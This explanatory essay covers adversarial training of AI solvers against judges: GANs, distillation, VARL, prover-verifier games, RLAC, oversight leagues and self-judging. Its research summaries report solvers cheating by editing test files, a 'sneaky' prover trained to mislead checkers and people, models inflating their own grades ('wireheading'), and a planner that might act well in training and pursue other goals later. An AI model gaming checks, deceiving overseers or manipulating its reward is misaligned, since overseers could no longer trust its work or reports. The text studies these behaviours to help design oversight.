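A solver that produces only a few kinds of output has suffered mode collapse. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs traces this to the order in which the solver and judge are optimised. The solver is meant to do well against the best judge that could respond to it. If the judge stays fixed while the solver trains, the solver's best choice is to make the single highest-scoring image every time. The judge then learns to reject that image, the solver switches to another, and the cycle repeats. Updating both networks together does not favour the intended order, and in practice the result often resembles the fixed-judge case.

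The tutorial describes the choice of loss as a less likely cause of collapse, because GANs with quite different losses collapse in the same way. Eide and colleagues' results suggest that the loss matters too.

Even without collapse, two networks trained against each other may not converge. In the tutorial's simplest example, one player changes x to lower the product xy, while the other changes y to raise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, but with infinitely small steps the players circle it forever. With simultaneous updates and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √1.01, so after 1,000 updates they are about 145 times as far from it as when they started.

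One partial remedy is to show the judge a batch of images together, so that it can detect when they are too similar. Another is to compute the solver's gradient through several of the judge's future updates, so that the gradient reflects how the judge will respond. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) derives a loss that addresses both collapse and instability, and proves that training with it converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. A simple GAN trained with this loss outperformed StyleGAN2, a much more elaborate system, on several image datasets.

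Collapse matters less when any one correct decision will do. A solver that always fills in the ward's timetable in the same valid way has collapsed, but that may not be a problem for the manager.

### Resemblance and correctness

A GAN's judge measures how much a decision resembles the references, which can differ from how likely the decision is to be correct. Suppose the references are the timetables in the ward manager's files. Of these, 95% follow the usual valid pattern, and 5% contain a mistake that leaves a nurse without a rest day. The solver has found another valid pattern that appears nowhere in the files.

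| Timetable | True correctness | Share of the files | Share of the solver's output | Best judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pattern | 1 | 95% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Missing rest day | 0 | 5% | 1% | 0.83 |
| New pattern | 1 | 0% | 49% | 0.00 |

The solver is right 99% of the time, yet the judge gives its highest score to the only invalid timetable and completely rejects the new valid one. This happens because the label 0 means "made by the solver", not "incorrect". If training reaches the equilibrium, the solver will match the files and its accuracy will fall to 95%. A larger judge or more files of the same kind would not help, because this judge is already the best possible one for its labels.

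The solver never sees the references and gets information about them only through the judge. As the tutorial points out, this gives the solver little opportunity to copy them. It also means that the solver cannot identify which references were mistakes.

### Adversarial distillation of language models

The same contest can train language models, with the policy gradient replacing the slope of the judge's score. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) applies it to distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Companies that sell access to a model often provide its text but not the probabilities behind it, so the usual approach is to imitate the text. In the paper's method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), the student is the solver, and the judge learns to score the teacher's response above the student's.

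*SODA* (2026) describes this procedure and proposes an alternative to it. The judge trains with the Bradley-Terry loss and the solver with the policy gradient. Before the adversarial training begins, the solver learns to imitate the teacher in one pass through the data, and the judge trains on comparisons. Without this warm-up, the judge could presumably distinguish the solver's answers from the teacher's by trivial cues.

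The judge can supply information that the teacher's owner withholds. If p is the teacher's distribution, the best possible judge under the Bradley-Terry loss gives a response the score

r(x,y) = log(p(y|x) / π(y|x))

plus a constant for each prompt. This is positive for responses that the teacher gives more often than the student and negative for those the student overuses. Its average over the student's responses is −KL(π‖p), so an update against a perfect judge would move the student towards the teacher's distribution. Ye and colleagues report that GAD consistently outperformed imitation and that the student's performance rivalled the teacher's. Nothing in the method distinguishes the teacher's good answers from its mistakes, so the student learns both.

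The score depends on π, so the same response can earn a different reward as the student changes. Suppose the teacher gives a response 1% of the time and the student gives it 10% of the time. The best judge scores it log 0.1, or −2.3. Once training has cut the student's rate to 0.1%, the score becomes +2.3, although the response is no better than before. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps some of the student's earlier responses among the judge's negative examples. If half of the negatives come from the earlier student, the response appears among them about 5% of the time and scores −1.6, so the reward changes less abruptly. However, training no longer targets exactly the teacher's distribution.

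### Adding resemblance to a correctness check

A check for correctness can prevent the solver from copying mistakes in the references, while the references can show it qualities that the check does not measure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine the two in a method they call VARL. The solver's reward is

R = (1 if the decision passes the check, otherwise 0) × J(x, φ(y))

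where J is the judge's probability that a person, or another source of demonstrations, produced the decision. The function φ selects what the judge can see. For bug fixes, it removes the solver's reasoning and leaves the program. The judge keeps training alongside the solver, which learns through GRPO with a KL penalty.

Multiplying the two parts means that a program that fails the check gets no reward, however human it looks. If a program passes by cheating and the judge scores it 0.02, the product is 0.02. The sum would be 1.02, which is more than an honest attempt that failed could ever get. In one of their tasks, where cheating was easy, the sum did much worse than the product. In bug fixing, the choice made little difference.

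| Task | Check | Result before VARL | Result after VARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in Python programs | Software tests | 50% fixed | 65% fixed |
| Writing stories | A language model prefers the story to a human one | 2% preferred | 22% preferred |
| Arithmetic puzzles with a test file the solver can alter | The altered test file | 20% truly solved | 60% truly solved |

When trained on the software tests alone, the solver fixed about as many bugs as with VARL, but it rewrote whole programs despite instructions not to. With VARL, the size of its edits closely matched that of human programmers' edits. Training on the story check alone produced a slightly higher preference rate than VARL, but more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

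Damani and colleagues used arithmetic puzzles to test whether the judge can stop the solver from exploiting a flawed check. The solver had to return its solution together with an unchanged test file, but it could pass by editing the file. Training on the check alone taught it to cheat, and no KL penalty they tried brought the cheating rate below 96%. A cheating answer can reuse most of the words of an honest one, so the penalty hardly affects it. With VARL, the cheating rate rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%.

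The solver cheated less often than the contest between judge and solver would predict. About 10% of the demonstrations, which another language model wrote, also contained cheating. An ideal judge would therefore score cheating above 0.5 whenever the solver cheated less than about 10% of the time, which would encourage the solver to cheat more. Damani and colleagues do not claim that the method will always prevent cheating.

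They also trained solvers on the judge's score alone. On bug fixing, these solvers made small, human-looking edits, but their accuracy did not improve. So the judge had learned the style of the human fixes but not what made them correct. If it had learned to recognise working programs, training on its score would have raised accuracy too.

The method also depends on φ, which determines what the judge sees. When the judge read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the solver's stories swung back and forth during training. Giving the judge short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier. Damani and colleagues still list instability among the method's main limitations.

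### Prover-verifier games

Known answers can also serve as the anchor. In 2021, Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games, in which a powerful prover tries to persuade a weaker verifier to accept a particular answer, whether or not it is right. The verifier's reward depends only on whether its decision is correct. Always accepting the prover's answer would lower that reward, so the verifier should learn to rely on evidence it can check, and the prover should learn to supply such evidence. Anil and colleagues proved that some versions of the game have equilibria of this kind, and that the order of play matters. Their experiments used small algorithmic tasks.

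Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the game to language models and grade-school maths in 2024. They trained three roles in repeated rounds:

1. A small judge learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using problems with known answers.
2. A helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the judge accepts.
3. A deceptive prover, which they call "sneaky", earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the judge accepts.

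The deceptive prover searches for the judge's false positives so that the judge can learn from them in the next round. The judge is small because a small model needs the steps spelled out, while a large one might accept an argument no person could follow.

The aim was legibility, meaning solutions that people can easily check. Training a solver only to get the right answer made its solutions less legible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these heavily optimised solutions as they did judging less optimised ones. During the game, people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, but the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a solver trained for correctness alone.

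People also became less accurate at checking the deceptive prover's solutions. The game therefore trains a model that can mislead people as well as the judge, and developers have to keep that model out of use.

Later systems have changed the opponents' roles or replaced the correctness check. Damani and colleagues describe a system in which one network learns to compose theorem-proving problems and is trained against another that has to solve them. A second system, from 2025, trains a reasoning model and a critic from demonstrations instead of a correctness check. A third, from 2026, keeps the check and uses the judge to assess whether individual steps are sound.

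### A critic that names one fault

In these schemes, the judge's verdict on a whole decision forms all or part of the reward. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the judge, called the critic, only points out a possible fault, and an external check determines whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the solver 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

A decision is correct only if it meets every requirement, so a single failure makes it incorrect. If the critic always named a failed requirement when there was one, checking that requirement alone would give the true value of c. Suppose the critic finds a real fault in a proportion h of the incorrect decisions, and the check makes no mistakes. A correct decision then always earns 1, and an incorrect one earns 1 − h on average. A weak critic therefore produces false positives but never rejects a correct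 decision. As with other judges, always missing one kind of fault does more harm than missing faults at random.

Wu and colleagues first trained solvers to write short biographies. The critic named one sentence and a claim in it that was probably false. To prevent the critic from inventing claims, a program confirmed that the claim appeared in that sentence. The program then checked the claim against Wikipedia. Wu and colleagues trained both networks with DPO, using outputs that passed the check as preferred examples and outputs that failed as rejected ones.

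The table gives the results for eight-sentence biographies and a solver with 8 billion weights.

| Training method | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | None |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | None |
| Check every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

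RLAC needed 5.7 times fewer checks than verifying every fact and ended with a slightly higher share of correct facts. With a smaller solver and three random seeds, RLAC's share was 0.831, compared with 0.793 for verifying every fact, so the advantage is probably not due to chance. But the same program checked facts in training and produced the final scores, so any errors it makes also affect the result.

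The evidence that the critic has to keep training is mixed. With the smaller solver, a frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts than a trained one, 0.825 against 0.817, because the solver wrote less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts and 3.8 incorrect ones with the frozen critic, compared with 21.6 and 4.8 with the trained critic and 19.6 and 12.1 before training. But the frozen critic soon lost its ability to find faults, and about 81% of the claims it flagged were true. With the trained critic, that figure had reached only about 60% by round 16. The training also depends on reliable checks. When Wu and colleagues replaced the check results with random labels, the share of correct facts fell to 0.607, below its starting value of 0.619.

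Wu and colleagues then applied the method to programming, where nobody can list every case a program has to handle. The critic proposed an input that might make the solver's program fail. The check ran that input through both the solver's program and a reference program and compared the outputs. A language model had written the reference programs, and the researchers kept only those that passed the existing tests. Using a different model to write them made almost no difference to the result.

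RLAC raised one solver's average score across the programming benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2 and another's from 55.1 to 56.6. Training on the existing tests raised them to 52.3 and 55.9, while training against a fixed reward model lowered the first to 49.1 and raised the second to 55.3. RLAC used about 2,000 training problems, compared with 22,000 for the other methods, and ran 192,000 tests, compared with 7.86 million for training on the existing tests. These savings in problems and tests are a stronger result than the small gains in accuracy.

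Here the frozen critic did worse than the trained one. Over three rounds, the share of its proposed inputs that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The solver trained with the frozen critic solved 92.1% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and the solver trained with the trained critic solved 93.3%, a difference of two problems.

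### Oversight leagues

RLAC works only where an external check can settle each accusation. An oversight league is a proposal for goals that nobody can check this way, such as acting in accordance with human values. It assumes that a capable enough solver can exploit any fixed judge, and that human judges cannot improve fast enough to keep up. The judge learns from a fixed set of good examples provided by people and a growing set of bad examples that the solver generates as it tries to exploit the judge.

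The name refers to the league of opponents that DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system. Each network trains against the other's current version and a mixture of its past versions, so that neither forgets old tricks. The judge also gets training that the solver does not, to keep it ahead:

- It trains against simulated future versions of the solver.
- It trains on examples with tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes.
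- It trains on examples that a search has altered until they score as highly as possible, with the label "bad".

The last idea suits a judge of photographs, because the image that scores highest for "dog" usually looks nothing like a real dog. It is riskier for timetables. If the judge is right, the highest-scoring timetable is valid, and labeling it "bad" teaches the judge to reject it.

The proposal also assumes that the two networks' abilities fall on a single scale. But a judge might be far ahead of the solver on double bookings and behind it on rest rules, and the solver needs only one weakness in the judge to exploit. No experiment has tested a complete oversight league.

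A more basic objection is that the judge may learn to recognise something other than what people want. Suppose the good examples are answers on which users clicked "Like". The judge could learn to recognise either "answers that users like" or "answers that serve users well", because both descriptions fit every example. The first is easier to measure, and training the judge and solver as opponents does not favour the second.

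A partly correct defense of this method is that the solver supplies an unlimited number of bad examples, each of which rules out some wrong definitions. A judge that had learned only that a timetable has 21 filled shifts would have to learn more as soon as the solver filled them with nonsense. GANs likewise come to produce images far closer to photographs than their first attempts, although the images often keep traces of the process.

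But the bad examples cannot show which of the two definitions is right. The solver learned from the judge, and the judge learned from the good examples, so the solver's outputs contain no further information about what people want. Nobody checks that the outputs labelled "bad" are bad, either. If the solver gives an answer that serves a user well but gets no "Like", the league counts it as a bad example, and the judge moves towards the wrong definition.

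### Whether an outside anchor answers the objection

GANs and adversarial distillation have the same problem, since their anchors are also sets of examples. It does less harm there because the goal is often to resemble the examples. The anchor defines success for a developer who wants images like a given set of photographs, or a cheaper copy of a particular model, but not for one who wants correct timetables.

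VARL's two anchors, the check and the demonstrations, can correct each other. The check rejects mistakes that the solver copies from the demonstrations, and the demonstrations discourage ways of passing the check that people rarely use. Neither anchor corrects a fault that passes the check and is common in the demonstrations. The arithmetic puzzles came close to this case, with cheating in 10% of the demonstrations, but Damani and colleagues leave noisier checks and smaller sets of demonstrations to future work.

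In prover-verifier games, if two definitions of success disagree about a training problem, the known answer shows which one is wrong. But the judge also has to extend what it learns to problems without known answers, where nothing tests it. Kirchner and colleagues directly measured how legible solutions were to people, so their evidence that the judge's preferences match human needs does not rest on the judge, but it covers only grade-school maths.

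RLAC's anchor overcomes the objection for each fault that the critic names, because the check does not depend on what either network has learned. It does not help with faults that the check cannot assess. For example, a biography can contain only true statements and still leave out everything important about the person. A critic that pointed out the omission would get no reward, because no single claim in the text is false, so training does not teach it to look for omissions.

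The ward manager could replace the automatic check. The critic's accusation might be that a new nurse works alone on Tuesday night, and the manager could confirm that this is true and that it matters without reading the rest of the timetable. Unwritten rules would then enter training one accusation at a time. But at ten seconds each, the 76,800 checks in the biography experiment would take the manager 213 hours.

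## One network or two

RLAC trains its critic and its solver as separate networks, but one network could do both jobs. DeepSeekMath-V2 partly combines them by starting the solver from the judge's weights. Sharing weights saves memory and may let the judge use what the solver has learned. But it may also pass the solver's errors on to the judge, or let the solver's training alter the judge.

### Four arrangements

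| Arrangement | What the judge and solver share | Does training the solver change the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | No weights, though their training data may overlap | No |
| Two copies of one starting model | Their starting weights | No |
| One model with two outputs | Everything except the output layers | Yes |
| One model prompted in two ways | All weights | Yes |

QED-Nano used a separate model, GPT-OSS-20B, to judge a much smaller solver. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a baseline in which the solver starts as Qwen3.5-9B and the judge is a frozen copy of the same model. The judge reads each question and proposed answer and decides whether the answer is correct. A "Yes" earns the solver a reward of 1, and any other response earns 0. Training does not change the judge, but it shares the solver's initial knowledge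 and misconceptions.

In a model with two outputs, shared layers compute a vector h from the input. One output layer converts h into probabilities for the next token, and the other converts it into a score, J = σ(w·h), where w is a vector of weights learned for judging. Gradients from both outputs' losses flow into the shared layers.

A single model can act as both solver and judge, with no separate parts for the two roles. It is the solver when the prompt asks for a solution and the judge when the prompt asks whether a solution is correct. To freeze the judge, developers have to save a copy of the model, which leaves them with two models that started out the same.

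### A judge that knows what the solver knows

A separate judge may not have learned something that the solver has. For example, a solver trained on thousands of timetables might learn that a certain pattern of shifts leaves nobody free to cover sickness on Sundays. A judge trained on a few hundred marked timetables may never learn this, in which case it cannot penalise the pattern.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, has sketched a way to give the judge this knowledge. One output of a model, the planner, proposes actions. Another output, the supervisor, answers people's questions about the consequences, such as how turning on a machine would affect the temperature of a room. People use the answers to score the planner's proposals. They also question the supervisor about its answers and score the answers for accuracy. The planner and supervisor share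 their internal layers and receive the same data, including the results of any tools the planner uses.

One objection is that the planner might learn to plan years ahead while the supervisor could still assess only the next day. Christiano replies by asking what would improve the planner without improving the supervisor, since both learn from the same data. The supervisor's answers need only be as accurate as the predictions behind the planner's choices. The shared layers already contain those predictions, so training could produce a supervisor that reports them, and would produce a different supervisor only if it achieved a lower loss.

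But something else might well achieve a lower loss. People score the supervisor's answers, so an answer that sounds right could score higher than an accurate one that they find hard to believe. Christiano's research concentrates on cases where the planner relies on a fact that the supervisor doesn't report. Sharing layers also doesn't address a planner that behaves well in training only to pursue other goals later, which he lists as a separate risk. The arrangement is a sketch without experimental support.

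### Shared blind spots

A judge that knows what the solver knows may also make the same mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) used 37 models and nine sets of problems to compare how models judge their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of unrelated models. It measured, in effect, the generation-verification gap for a judge that accepts or rejects solutions.

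Models gained least from judging their own solutions and most from judging solutions by models from other families. The gain shrank as the solver's and judge's solutions became more alike. Better solvers wrongly accepted more solutions from themselves and from models in the same family, but slightly fewer from unrelated models.

Self-checking by the solver, rather than favouritism, could explain this. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of those from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. If a solver has already corrected every error it can detect, only errors it can't detect remain when it judges its own solution. Either way, training with a judge that accepts those errors will reinforce them. The study used the judges only to filter solutions and did not train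 them for that purpose.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates a model's general tendency to favor its own answers from a specific tendency to accept its own mistakes. Six models judged answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. They tended to accept their own answers more readily than other models', and the difference was larger on average when the answers were wrong.

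A judge's bias toward its own answers is more harmful when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers more than that of correct ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones from other models, but 92% and 45% of its own. The difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers falls from 0.60 to 0.47, so the training signal is weaker even though the judge accepts more correct answers. The wrong answers it accepts are also ones this solver tends to give.

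Self-judging can still work well enough. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a solver with 1.5 billion weights acted as its own judge while training on open-ended questions. It did nearly as well as solvers trained with judges of 7, 8 and 30 billion weights, and on two medical benchmarks it was level or slightly behind. A solver this small may be unable to use the better judgments of a larger model, so the result may not hold for stronger solvers.

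Developers can also reduce the effect of one model's mistakes by using several solvers. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) has each solver answer a question several times, averages how often each answer appears across the solvers, and bases every solver's reward on those averages. Suppose one solver gives the wrong answer, 24, in 80% of its attempts and the right one, 21, in 10%, while two others each give 24 in 10% of attempts and 21 in 60%. A reward based only on the first solver's answers would favor 24, but the averages are 33% for 24 and 43% for 21. The method fails if the other solvers make the same mistake.

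### A solver that sets its own grade

Shared weights create another problem when the judge's score is the training signal. If one set of weights θ produces both the decision y and its score J, the gradient of the loss −log J has two parts:

dL/dθ = −(1/J) × [(∂J/∂y)(dy/dθ) + ∂J/∂θ]

The first part is the chain rule for a frozen judge. The second changes the judge so that it gives the same decision a higher score. With shared weights, developers have to block the second part deliberately, for example by treating the score as a fixed number. The solver's updates still alter the judge, but they no longer push it directly towards higher scores.

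In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had models write an answer and then grade it between 0 and 1. The grade was the reward, and the policy gradient updated the model on both the answer and the grade. If honest grades average at most r, a model that always gives itself 1 gains on average at least 1 − r per answer over honest grading, however bad its answers are. Africa and Ting call this wireheading, which means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.

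Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 7 and 8 billion weights, were trained on three tasks. When Llama wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles, its grades rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its accuracy reached about 0.20 when an outside measure supplied the reward. Mistral also inflated its grades on single-digit arithmetic, but still got 75% of the answers right.

In a third version, the models graded themselves but the grades did not affect the reward. On summaries, the average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward, so removing the incentive removed only part of the inflation. Some of the rest may come from measuring accuracy by overlap with a reference summary, which can be low even for a good summary. On arithmetic and on classifying film reviews, the average grade was close to accuracy or below it.

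The solver in this experiment has unusually direct control over its reward because it writes the reward itself. DeepSeek's solver also graded itself, but its reward for self-grading depended on agreement with a separate judge, so it could not gain simply by claiming a perfect score.

### Whether each skill helps the other

Learning to judge might make a network a better solver, even if the network should not supply its own reward. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 either to solve maths problems or to judge their own answers, but not both. For judging, a model sampled answers to each problem, a program marked them against the known answer, and the model earned a reward only when its verdict matched the program's. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

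The table gives average accuracy at solving problems from six maths benchmarks. It includes three ways of combining the two kinds of training.

| Training | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Judging only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Judging first, then solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
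| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Training models only to judge answers matched training them only to solve problems, and it led to much shorter solutions, averaging 1,152 tokens instead of 4,458 in the largest model. Learning to judge probably helps with solving because checking an answer often requires working through the problem. When Chen and colleagues gave the models partial solutions containing deliberate mistakes, the models trained to judge were much better at recovering from the mistakes.

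However, training on solving is a weak baseline here. In the smallest model, it raised majority-vote accuracy on MATH problems only from 52.2% to 54.2%. Training on judging also did worse on hard problems, which the averages don't show. On the 2025 AIME, the largest model scored 11.7% after training on judging, compared with 18.1% after training on solving.

Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to solve problems does not teach it to judge solutions. Their smallest model judged another model's solutions with about 46% accuracy both before and after training on solving, and with 62% after training on judging. But in their largest model, training on solving raised judging accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as far as the 69.5% reached by training on judging. Their conclusion may therefore hold only for small models. They did not test larger models, and they tested little outside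 mathematics.

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained one model in both roles at once, on programming problems. The objective was a weighted sum:

total objective = solving objective + λ × judging objective

The solving reward was 1 if a program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. For judging, the same model read two of its own programs and scored each one. The judging reward for each program was 1 − |v − c| if v, the score rescaled to between 0 and 1, was within 0.2 of the true value c, and 0 otherwise.

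Joint training raised the solver's first-attempt accuracy by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points on three benchmarks, compared with training on solving alone. Both methods had a budget of eight outputs per problem, so the jointly trained model wrote half as many programs as the other model. Judging the model's latest programs worked better than judging programs it had written before training.

Singh and colleagues describe two ways joint training can collapse. In one, the judge gives every program a middle score. This would always earn half the reward, but the 0.2 limit rules it out.

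When one network is both solver and judge, the solver can also start to produce empty or obviously wrong programs. These fail the tests but are very easy to judge, so the judging reward rises while the solver gets worse. Singh and colleagues prevented this by training the judge only on pairs that contained at least one correct program, so a pair of empty programs earned no reward. With separate networks, this incentive would not exist, because the judge's reward would not affect the solver's weights.

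### Teaching a judge with the reference solution

Joint training teaches a judge to give correct verdicts, but a solver can do more with an explanation of what went wrong. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found a way to teach this without human comments. Like Zhang and colleagues, they made flaws easier to find by showing a model the reference solution, but they used one model as both teacher and student:

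1. The solver attempts a problem.
2. The student judge reads the problem and the attempt, and writes a verdict with feedback.
3. The teacher, which is the same model with the reference solution added to its prompt, assigns its own probabilities to the words of that feedback.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence as the loss.
5. A separate reward encourages correct verdicts.

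After training, the judge no longer needs the reference. Training the judge simply to copy the teacher's feedback did not work. Wu and Raghunathan think this is because the judge learned to continue the teacher's sentences, but had to continue its own after training.

The judge was tested in a loop with a solver. The solver wrote a solution, the judge accepted it or explained what was wrong, and the solver revised it, for up to 20 rounds. Both were based on Qwen3-8B. The "hard" maths problems were those that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, and the "hardest" were those it never solved in 32 attempts.

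The loop solved 27.4% of the hard problems with the trained judge and 20.6% with an untrained one. A solver four times as large solved 17.8% without a judge. On the hardest science questions, the trained judge raised accuracy from 1.5% to 21.0%, while accuracy with an untrained judge was only 2.1%.

Better feedback accounts for part of the gain. When Wu and Raghunathan replaced the judge's verdicts with true ones, the untrained judge's comments added 5.2 points on hard problems over only telling the solver that it was wrong, and the trained judge's comments added another 3.2. In one problem, each term of a sequence after the first 2,020 is the average of the previous 2,020. The solver wrongly assumed that the limit was the average of the starting terms. The untrained judge accepted this, while the trained judge identified the error. But the trained judge's comments are not always sound. In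 a problem about a slow watch, it called the solver's figure of 140 hours incorrect and then calculated 140 hours itself.

The judge does not need to be as large as the solver. With a trained judge of 4 billion weights, the same solver reached 26.4% on hard problems, almost matching the 27.4% it reached with the trained judge of 8 billion. With a trained judge of 1.7 billion, it reached 21.7%, about the same as with the untrained judge of 8 billion.

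Wu and Raghunathan also tried DeepSeek's approach of rewarding a judge for the quality of its analyses. They did not have DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so they used GPT-5.2 to grade the analyses, and the reward had little effect. This is little evidence about the original meta-verifier, which DeepSeek trained on experts' scores and used on proofs.

### The judge as adviser

Wu and Raghunathan then trained the solver inside the loop, with the judge frozen. They started from a solver that had stopped improving under ordinary training on final answers. Its first-attempt accuracy without the judge rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. Continuing the ordinary training for the same number of steps brought no gain.

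In this training, the solver was rewarded only if its last answer was correct, which a program checked against the known answer. The judge gave advice that the solver could use along the way, but it was not the loss function. If the judge accepted a wrong answer, the loop would end early and the solver would get no reward, so training gave the solver no incentive to exploit the judge's mistakes. Bad advice could still waste attempts.

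Advice can also give the solver more successes to learn from. If it raises the success rate on a problem from 2% to 10%, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes at least one success rises from 15% to 57%. This may explain why training in the loop improved even the first attempt, though Wu and Raghunathan did not test this explanation directly.

They did compare the trained judge with a solver that advised itself. The table averages the hard and hardest problems.

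| How the solver was trained | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Continuing from the first half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| Advice from itself | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Advice from the trained judge | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Self-advice produced about four fifths of the gain at the first attempt. The remaining difference of 1.4 points, on about 300 problems, may be due to chance. After 20 rounds, the trained judge was 3.9 points ahead, probably because its better comments help again in each round. The trained judge had separate weights but had also learned from reference solutions, and this extra training may account for its whole advantage.

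### When separate weights matter

Separate weights matter most when the judge's score is the solver's only reward. In that case, the solver's updates must not be able to raise the score by changing the judge, and using a frozen copy of the solver as the judge prevents this. But a copy tends to miss the same errors as the solver, so a judge from another model family is safer when nothing else would catch them. Lu and colleagues found support for this choice in filtering solutions, but did not test it in training.

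When the reward depends on whether an answer is actually correct, one network can both solve and judge. Chen, Singh and Wu and their colleagues all trained their solvers with known answers or software tests, so a mistaken judgment could not earn a solver a reward for a wrong answer. Sharing a network can still cause problems, as the empty programs show, but developers can see the damage in the test results.

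The ward's developers have true values of c only for the timetables that the manager has marked. Since those marks are reliable, the developers could also train the solver to judge the marked timetables. For new weeks, they could take the solver's reward from a frozen judge built on a different model. None of these experiments tested that combination.
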